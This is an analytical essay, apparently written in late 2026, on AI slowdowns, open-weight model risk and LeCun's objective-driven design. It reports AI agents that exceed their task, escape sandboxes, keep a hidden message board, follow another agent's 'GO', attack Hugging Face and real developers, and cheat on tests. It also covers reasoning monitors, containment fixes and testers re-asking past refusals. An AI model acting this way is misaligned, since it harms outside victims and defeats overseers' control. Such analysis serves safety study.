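A crude calculation shows how much the case for a slowdown depends on the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, which is extremely optimistic, and a slowdown put this off by one year. About 30 million people would die whom AI would have saved. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Hubinger puts that chance above 10% within a decade, so by his estimate the delay would have to remove about a twenty-fifth of the risk,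 and a year of extra safety work might well do that. LeCun thinks the risk is practically zero, so in his view a delay could not reduce it enough to make up for the deaths. The calculation leaves out future generations and smaller disasters, both of which would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out every benefit of AI except longer lives.

The other large problem is that rivals may carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Amodei accepts this argument against a complete stop. In a passage Lifland quotes, he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. Lifland and the AI Futures Project would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United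 States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

The objection about rivals is strong against one company slowing down alone and weaker against an agreement that outsiders can verify. But a badly designed agreement could do harm, for example by slowing only the firms that obey it. One signatory of the July statement warned there that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

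### How much time has Anthropic bought?

There is hardly any case for slowing development, as far as forecasters can tell. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay and other companies are continuing all of their work.

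Anthropic's separate 14-day wait, before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, may do more because it applies again to every such model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shorter end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the whole industry, delayed it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

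All these figures come from models of a process that nobody has observed in full, so the exact number of days means little. But Amodei wanted pacing to provide "an extra year or two", and by this estimate his proposed wait would gain about four months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

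The 14-day wait is more useful as a trial. Anthropic can find out whether its researchers can follow such a rule, how much it slows them down, and what they learn about a model in two weeks. Congress would need to know this before requiring a longer wait.

### Bengio and the middle position

Yoshua Bengio thinks that AI development should slow down and that the companies cannot be trusted to arrange it. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025, he supported a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. On 8 October 2026, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

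That advice conflicts with Amodei's "race to the top", which depends on careful people staying and making their company an example. If they all leave, the people who remain may be less careful, but those who stay also help the company go faster, as Coxon did during his years in pretraining. Bengio shares LeCun's distrust of powerful AI companies and still wants a slowdown.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with both camps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which is consistent with the Riemann proof and Epoch's test. They expect the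 effects of AI to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, rather than rely on controlling the technology.

This argument is convincing for medicine or office work, where a hospital may take years to adopt a tool that already exists. It is less convincing for attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for anybody to reorganise, and a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Defenders are usually slower. Project Glasswing, for example, found vulnerabilities faster than people could repair them. Resilience and pacing are therefore more compatible than the argument between the two camps suggests. A few extra months are much more useful if hospitals and software companies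 spend them repairing their systems.

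## What is gained and lost by open access to advanced models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use, study and change the model, and the developer can't take it back. For most models, this does far more good than harm. For the few that could do serious damage, whether release does more good than harm depends on how much more harm it lets people do than they already could, and on how soon another open model would have caught up anyway. Most estimates from 2026 put open models three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a company that withholds a model mainly gains time.

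### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun made the argument at length in June 2026, at VivaTech and in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of the keynote in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He predicted that everyone would soon have digital helpers that see and hear what their users do, and said people already ask an assistant instead of going to a primary source.

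If a few companies in the United States and China own all the AI assistants, those companies will influence what most of the world reads. LeCun thinks this would endanger languages, cultures and democracy even if nobody intended it, because no AI system is unbiased. People therefore need many different assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, so he thinks open models that anyone can adapt are the only way to get that variety. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him, according to *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

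Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some appealing examples of open AI. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. In East Africa, a small model that runs on a phone lets farmers diagnose a sick cassava plant from its leaves, even where there is no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and chose cases that support its position. Neither case needs a frontier model, and Amodei doesn't want to restrict small models like these.

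LeCun's worry about dependence on foreign companies applies to frontier models too, and the US block on Fable and Mythos 5 in June is the best evidence for it. Foreign customers lost both models overnight because of a letter from an American cabinet secretary. US officials could not have switched off an open model that a hospital in Lyon was running on its own computers.

### The printing press

French Tech Journal reported that LeCun said at VivaTech that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the printing press, which later brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He thinks LLMs spread knowledge in the same way. At the UN, he said that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting printing in the 15th century to control what people read.

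The comparison works well for facts. Stopping a chatbot from answering a question achieves little if any good library has the answer. Printing also spread some terrible books, including a popular manual for witch-hunters, and hardly anyone now thinks banning presses would have been better.

LeCun's comparison to books leaves out that AI agents can act on their own. Someone who reads a manual on burglary still has to learn to pick the lock, but an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack for a person who couldn't follow written instructions for one. This difference matters more as agents improve.

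LeCun also said at VivaTech that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those. Email providers catch most spam by filtering the messages that pass through their servers. The developer of a closed model can similarly filter what passes through its servers, but someone who runs an open model at home has no provider in between. The email example therefore supports closed models more than open ones.

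LeCun's comparison of AI with internet software is stronger. He told the UN that in the late 1990s, anyone who wanted to start a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, ordinary computers running open-source software had replaced them. He expects the same to happen in AI because open platforms are cheaper, more secure and easier to run privately.

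LeCun is probably right about price and privacy, but security is different. People who run open-source software usually want it fixed. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix and sensible users install it. If a published AI model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, its developer can publish a safer version, but criminals will keep the old one.

### Project Tapestry

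Open weights alone do not give a country much say in how a model works. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. The AI Alliance, the non-profit coalition behind Project Tapestry, similarly complains that the institution that trains an open model still chooses its training data and objectives. Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, so a country that adopts one may come to depend on Beijing instead of California, although it can keep its copy of the model.

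Tapestry is LeCun's answer. It uses federated learning, a method by which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data:

1. Each participant gets a copy of the same model and trains it on its own data, using its own computers.
2. The training changes the copy's parameters. The participant shares the changed parameters and keeps the data.
3. The project combines everyone's parameters, for example by averaging them, and sends the result back for another round.

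Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Australia. The average is 0.54, so the shared model has learned a little from both countries. A real model has billions of parameters and goes through many rounds.

On 1 September 2026 Tapestry announced its first result, which AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* summarises. Four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. Participants included BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. The project also promised to publish its unfavourable findings.

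LeCun told the UN that such a collaboration could outperform the proprietary systems. A trial at four sites does not come close to showing this. Computers training a frontier model must exchange numbers constantly, which is much faster within one data centre than between continents. Keeping data local does not fully guarantee privacy either, since a model's parameters can reveal traces of its training data.

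If Tapestry overtook the closed models, its members would be publishing the most capable model in the world, and nobody could withdraw it. In his keynote, LeCun offered no test for whether such a model would be too dangerous to publish. He thinks people greatly overstate the dangers.

### Amodei's testimony in 2023

At a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Amodei gave the testimony that LeCun attacked in November 2026. He told the senators that a company running its own model can monitor users, cut them off, and change what the model is willing to do (观察者网 has the fullest version of the remark). The company can do none of this with a model it has released without such controls. "It is entirely out of your hands," he said, according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. He thought open-source models were on "a very dangerous path"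 as they grew.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces his opening statement, in which he asked for new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside companies and government experts. He did not ask for a ban. His main fear was biological weapons. He said that some steps in making them require knowledge that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks, and that AI could already supply parts of it, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all of it within two to three years.

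Senator Hawley voiced the same worry as LeCun at the hearing, calling a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare".

The testimony is more than three years old, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei wants now. According to the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wants safety tests for the most capable models, not a ban on open ones. He still thinks nobody can withdraw published weights, and he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He again uses biology as his example. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population against that virus would take years.

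He still wrote that models "may be able to" do this, so his 2023 forecast looks early, at the least. He also admits that testing would work only if it were global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. This is the biggest practical weakness in his plan, because even if an American law stopped American companies from publishing dangerous models, a criminal in Ohio could download a Chinese one.

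His technical point from 2023 has held up well. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sees many benefits in open models, agrees in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these means of control once they publish the weights. The hospital in Lyon benefits from this because nobody can switch off its model, but the same is true of a model used by a criminal.

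### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the extra harm that a release makes possible, is a fair standard for both arguments. Suppose that 100 criminals a year attempt a type of attack with existing tools and five succeed. If an open model helps one more succeed, the marginal risk is one successful attack a year, however frightening the model looks in a demonstration. But if the model also enables 1,000 unskilled people a year to try, and 1% of them succeed, it adds another ten successful attacks. Making an attack easier to attempt can therefore do more harm than making experts better at it.

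LeCun's comparison with printing implies that the marginal risk is close to zero because the knowledge is already public, whereas Amodei's testimony implies that the risk is higher because some of the knowledge is hard to find. Tests can show who is right about a particular model.

The result of a risk test depends on what the testers compare the model with. A new open model may add very little to what the last open model could do, and developers often use this as a reason to publish. But if each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, total danger grows by 63%, even though no single release looks important. It is better to compare a model with both the previous open model and a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with a search engine.

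### What the studies found

OpenAI ran one of the most useful tests in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, because a hostile user could do the same. They trained it to use a web browser for biological tasks relevant to creating threats, and separately trained it on hacking contests. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models.

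The design was sensible, since testing a model only as published reveals little about what it could do after someone modifies it. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and its team could only try the methods it knew about in 2025.

The Chinese company Z.ai showed in 2026 how much further training can change a model. According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, and all the improvement came from later training. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities, and Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. Anyone with enough money and skill could have tried something similar with the published weights of GLM-5.2. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed how much further training could improve its hacking ability.

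Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can often undo this with little effort. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

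This is very promising, but it has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, for example with a search tool. The models were also small. The method probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out texts about dangerous viruses and still have a model that programs well, but finding security holes takes much the same skills as writing software.

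In July 2026, two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested AI models' hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test. In one part, the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 (open weights) | Most capable US models |
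|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Full control of the target, in 41 tasks based on known browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This shows that an open model can attack a small, badly protected network by itself once somebody has given it a way in. The one-in-ten success rate may not hold against a real company, because the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

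AISI's own testers also had little trouble with safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. A run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The low price helps legitimate start-ups just as much.

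Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a more worrying result in October 2026. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to produce working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI leaves users less time to install the update before someone exploits that flaw.

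Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were breaking in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a technology company with many AI specialists, so its success is little evidence of how a hospital would do.

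### How far behind are open models?

On 3 December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. He counts the days from when a proprietary model reaches a score to when an open one matches it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives one of the year's longer estimates.

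| Source | When | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | April 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

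The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test whose questions are public, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag somewhat. The lag can also change suddenly. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, but warned that open models might not be able to repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

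The few months before open models catch up are valuable to defenders if they use them. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* when he argued in June that there was little point in debating who should have Mythos while open models were improving so fast. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If software companies need eight months to repair their most serious flaws and open models catch up in four, withholding the best closed model gives them half the time they need. In Project Glasswing, where repairs fell behind discoveries, more engineers to fix the software might have helped as much as a longer delay.

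Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag a little. Amodei says that distillation keeps Chinese models within a few months of American ones, and a competitor cannot distil a model it cannot use. Once an open model has caught up, though, restricting the closed one still inconveniences honest users but does little to hinder criminals. A developer that withholds a model should therefore say in advance when it will compare the model with the best open ones again and review its decision.

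The largest open models need expensive computers, so there is a further delay before everybody can run a model that capable at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year. Until then, many users have to rent computing power, and the company renting it out has some chance of noticing misuse.

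### Between open and closed

Z.ai tried a compromise in August 2026. It delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

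Staged release makes sense for open weights because the last stage is irreversible. But two weeks is very short. In the case of Mythos, many of the vulnerabilities that Glasswing had found were still unrepaired even after nine weeks. A delay is also useful only if the company would cancel the release in response to bad results.

Giving defenders early access helps them without giving everyone else the same capabilities, provided that the right defenders are included. Google and Microsoft are obvious candidates, but it is harder to find the volunteer who maintains a small piece of code that thousands of companies depend on, or a hospital in Jamaica with one person in charge of its computers. Neither would have to apply for access to an open model.

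AISI notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, which a chatbot account doesn't provide. A company could let outside researchers work with the weights on its own secure computers, without giving them a copy. That would protect the model from theft, but the company could still favour friendly researchers or forbid them to publish embarrassing results, so it should not have the final say over who gets access or what they publish.

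In 2026, those who controlled access to advanced models mostly decided for themselves who would get it. Anthropic picked the first users of Mythos, the US Commerce Department approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5, and Z.ai selected its own partners. LeCun has a strong case against this. He said at VivaTech that there was "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people are capable of controlling AI. Even someone who shares Amodei's fears can see that a company should not decide alone which hospitals get protection first.

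A public body could do this better by publishing its criteria, answering applications by a deadline and letting rejected applicants appeal. Applicants might have to show what software or services they protect, how many people depend on them and how they would keep the model from being stolen. An American agency would be tempted to favor American applicants, so foreign governments would need a role in the decisions too.

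The same body could oversee tests before release. The White House has a voluntary programme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open ones. Open models need this review more, because their developers have to find any dangers before publishing the weights, while a closed model can still be withdrawn after release.

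## Can engineering take the place of limits?

Engineering can't replace limits yet. Better engineering would have prevented some of the worst AI incidents of 2026, so LeCun is right to complain about how companies contain their agents. But most of the design he calls safe doesn't exist, and nobody has a reliable way to make LLM agents behave well. After one escape in September, OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for more than a week so its engineers could make repairs.

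### Objective-driven AI

LeCun wants to replace LLM agents with objective-driven AI, which predicts the results of several possible plans and then follows the one with the best predicted result. He thinks LLM agents mostly skip this step and go straight from a situation to an action. He described the design in detail in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and admitted that hardly any of its ideas were new. Control engineers have chosen actions in a similar way since the 1950s. The key difference, according to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), is that LeCun's system has to learn for itself how the world works.

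The world model makes the predictions, and a short formula describes it:

`s[t+1] = f(s[t], a[t])`

Here s[t] is the system's description of the world at one moment, a[t] is an action it might take, and s[t+1] is the description that the world model f predicts for the next moment. By feeding each prediction back into the formula, the system can predict the result of a long series of actions. It then gives each plan a score:

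`total cost = task cost + guardrail costs`

The task cost is high if the plan fails to do the job. The guardrail costs are high if the plan leads to something the designers want to rule out, and the system adds them up for every step along the way. It works in a cycle:

1. It forms a description of the current situation from its cameras or other inputs.
2. It proposes a plan, and the world model predicts each situation the plan would lead to.
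3. It adds up the costs and changes the plan to lower the total, until it can't find anything better.
4. It carries out only the first action or first few actions, looks at the world again and starts over.

Stopping to look again is sensible because it gives the system a chance to correct a bad prediction before the error grows.

In LeCun's 2022 paper, later training cannot change the system's most basic costs, including the guardrails. He thinks this is necessary to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". A separate, trainable part called the critic estimates costs too far ahead for the system to simulate.

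An objective-driven system would fix a real weakness of LLMs. In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that a prompt specifies an LLM's objective only weakly, because the result depends on how the developer trained the model. He said an objective-driven system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and he called it safe by construction.

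JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's method for training the world model. It learns a simplified description of the scene in a video and predicts only that. Trying to predict every pixel of the next moment would waste computation on details such as the texture of a carpet. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) compare JEPA's approach with the gas law taught at school, which can be used to predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any of its molecules are.

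Simplifying also creates a safety problem, because a guardrail can only respond to what is in the description. A world model can safely leave out the pattern on a carpet, but if it leaves out a glass door or a sleeping cat, the system will classify a dangerous plan as safe.

### Two routes through a hospital

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine across a hospital. Each second adds 1 penalty point, and the guardrail adds 1,000 points multiplied by the predicted chance of hitting somebody. The short route goes through a crowded ward and takes 20 seconds, with a 10% chance of hitting somebody. A detour through an empty corridor takes 45 seconds and is safe.

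With a correct prediction, the short route costs 20 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 120 points and the detour costs 45, so the robot takes the detour. The other rows of the table each change one thing:

| Situation | Cost of the short route | Cost of the detour | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is right | 20 + 100 = 120 | 45 | the detour |
| The world model predicts a 1% chance of collision instead of 10% | 20 + 10 = 30 | 45 | the short route |
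| The designers forgot to include collisions | 20 | 45 | the short route |
| The designers set the penalty at 100 points instead of 1,000 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 45 | the short route |

The robot's arithmetic is correct in every row. LeCun's design guarantees that the system will look for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and that plan is safe only if the predictions and the costs are good enough.

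Searching through many plans makes bad predictions more dangerous. If the robot considers 1,000 dangerous shortcuts and the world model wrongly rates 1% of them as safe, ten dangerous plans will look both quick and harmless. The search will probably choose one of those ten, because it selects for plans that are quick and predicted to be harmless.

Designers could forbid any plan with more than a 2% predicted chance of a collision, so that a fast delivery could never outweigh the risk. That would help with the penalty that was too small, but not with the wrong prediction or the forgotten cost. A world model could also estimate how reliable its predictions are, and the robot could avoid plans whose results it can't predict well. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says he wants future systems to know how reliable their predictions are, but he also says that a system unsure what an action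 will do should take the action and see, so that it learns. That is a good way for a robot to learn about toys, but in a crowded ward it could injure someone.

The hardest problem may be harms that designers forget to penalize. They would remember collisions, but they might forget that a parked robot can block a fire exit. Collisions are also easier to define than deceiving someone, or using a password that its owner left online by mistake. LeCun acknowledged in July 2025 that designing objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he thought it was feasible.

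Another difficulty is that the system in his 2022 paper doesn't always have to plan its actions. Because planning is slow, the system can also train a faster part to imitate its plans, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking. This part picks an action directly from the situation, without consulting the world model or the costs. The guardrails influenced what it learned, but they don't check its actions. Unless designers added such a check, the guarantee would cover only the actions that the system plans.

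### What LeCun has and hasn't built

*World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, presents several working systems. DINO-WM plans a robot's movements by searching for actions that bring the predicted scene close to a target scene. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, and a version that takes actions into account also plans for robots. A newer system, LeWorldModel, uses a different method to prevent a well-known training failure in which the system describes every scene identically, so its predictions are always right. These results make the basic idea plausible.

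The complete design is still a proposal, and the slides call it a "long-term vision". LeCun wants a hierarchy of world models that can plan at different levels of detail, with guardrails at each level. To travel from an office in New York to Paris, for example, a person first decides to go to the airport, then to take a taxi, then to walk downstairs. LeCun's 2022 paper doesn't explain how the system would divide a big task into smaller ones, and he called the part responsible for this "the most mysterious". *VJEPA* (2026), a paper that extends his method, describes the hierarchical version as a blueprint without a concrete training objective or algorithm.

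Guardrails are even less developed. The slides include them in diagrams of the future system, but the diagram of DINO-WM has only one quantity to minimize, the distance from the target. A robot that can move an object to the right place has passed a test of prediction, but this doesn't show whether a guardrail would hold when breaking it would make the task much easier.

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence. In the July 2025 talk he expected AI to reach the level of a rat or a cat first, which would leave time to make it safe. That may well be true of his own systems, but Amodei was worried about LLM agents 6 to 12 months away, and LeCun's design can't make those agents safe unless their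 developers rebuild them.

### Can fine-tuning make an LLM safe?

In Seoul LeCun also proposed fine-tuning existing LLMs so that they don't give dangerous answers. He has been much less confident about this elsewhere. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a talk in Paris in which he wanted AI to be safe "by design" instead of relying on fine-tuning, as LLMs do.

LeCun told Manyika that people can ask an infinite number of questions and developers can train a model on only some of them, so there is "always a long tail" of questions that the training didn't cover. He was talking about stupid answers, but the argument applies just as well to dangerous ones. His remark in Seoul is consistent with this argument if he meant that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer, but not if he meant that it makes limits unnecessary.

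Developers behave as though fine-tuning isn't enough. Anthropic added separate classifiers to Fable to catch dangerous requests, but researchers at Amazon still found a way past its safeguards. Users can often undo an open model's safety training altogether.

Agents make the problem harder because a dangerous answer is easier to recognise than a dangerous series of actions. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but an agent may take thousands of steps, nearly all of them ordinary, and go wrong by using a password it was never supposed to have.

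Training can also make an agent behave worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one training run of the model mainly responsible for the July break-in, agents increasingly cheated by looking for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this. If a developer rewards finished tasks without noticing that some agents cheated, it also rewards the cheating.

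OpenAI got a much better result by changing what surrounds the model. When it gave its agents the instructions and software that normally come with ChatGPT, their tendency to attack computer systems in a similar test could fall more than 100-fold. Even that may not be enough for a company that runs agents on a huge scale. If agents without these protections attacked something in 1 task out of 100, a 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 1 in 10,000, and a company that ran a million such tasks could still expect 100 attacks.

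OpenAI found it hard to get the balance right even after July. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back in September, had become more persistent. Customers want this because a persistent agent tries something else when its first attempt fails, but such an agent is also more likely to try something it isn't allowed to do. The engineering worked in this case, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release and the company delayed the model as a result.

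### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

LeCun explained the rogue agents of 2026 by saying they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", as Constantin reported. He is claiming both that the containment failed and that there was nothing wrong with how the agents behaved. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the first claim much better than the second.

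OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had to stay offline, but their sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents got through it using flaws that nobody knew about. They had also turned the service into a message board. After the agents caused an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages. By 8 July, the agents had both the internet connection and a message board again.

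People missed warnings as well. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't realise what the messages meant. OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. So LeCun's description of the attack as "totally preventable" looks fair.

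However, the agents went beyond their task, which was to attack a particular piece of software inside the test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the assignment covered the target and "not external HF", meaning Hugging Face. It paused, but after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, it carried on as if it had permission. A different agent described the hacking as "clearly unethical" and took no part. All of them were under the same bad containment, so it can't explain why some attacked and others refused.

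The test made cheating more likely. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents had found the right answer by cheating days earlier, but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check their method. The extra hacking didn't improve their scores.

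OpenAI made changes to both the containment and the training:

- **Containment.** It built more isolated sandboxes and extra barriers, so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also began using its own models to look for weak points.
- **Monitoring.** It now requires a check of the written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or testing. If a severe alert comes in and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.
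- **Conduct.** It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

If leaky sandboxes had been the whole problem, OpenAI would not have needed the changes to training.

### The British test of Mythos 5

Later the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident, which doesn't fit LeCun's explanation very well. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests attacked real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute as saying that the attacks failed and that it knew of no resulting harm. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute called the attacks "unprompted" and treated the matter as a serious security incident. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert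 malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's developer refused it.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Comparing the models' rates requires knowing how many runs each had, so these totals alone don't show that Mythos 5 is 8.5 times as likely to attack.

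The institute had left internet access on, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which is normal in a test of the worst a model can do. Leaving the connection open was a mistake in the test's design, and tighter network controls would probably have prevented the attacks. But the open connection only made the attacks possible, and most runs had no such incident.

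Even if Mythos 5 mistook the real targets for part of the exercise, the network would be only partly at fault. An agent that can't tell a stranger's project from a test target also needs better training.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls to future tests. It has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. It can't retrain Mythos 5, so its own repairs are all on the containment side. The institute pointed out that its test conditions differ from the way customers use the model.

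LeCun's explanation works better for four other incidents, which Anthropic found in its own records. An outside partner had built hacking tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. Claude was wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An objective-driven agent acting on the same false information could have gone wrong too, because its world model would have predicted that an attack would hurt nobody, and its guardrails would not have penalized the attack.

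### The escape that led to OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had already slowed down in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed this to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI described its new barriers between models and the internet on 26 August, but another research model got out on 20 September.

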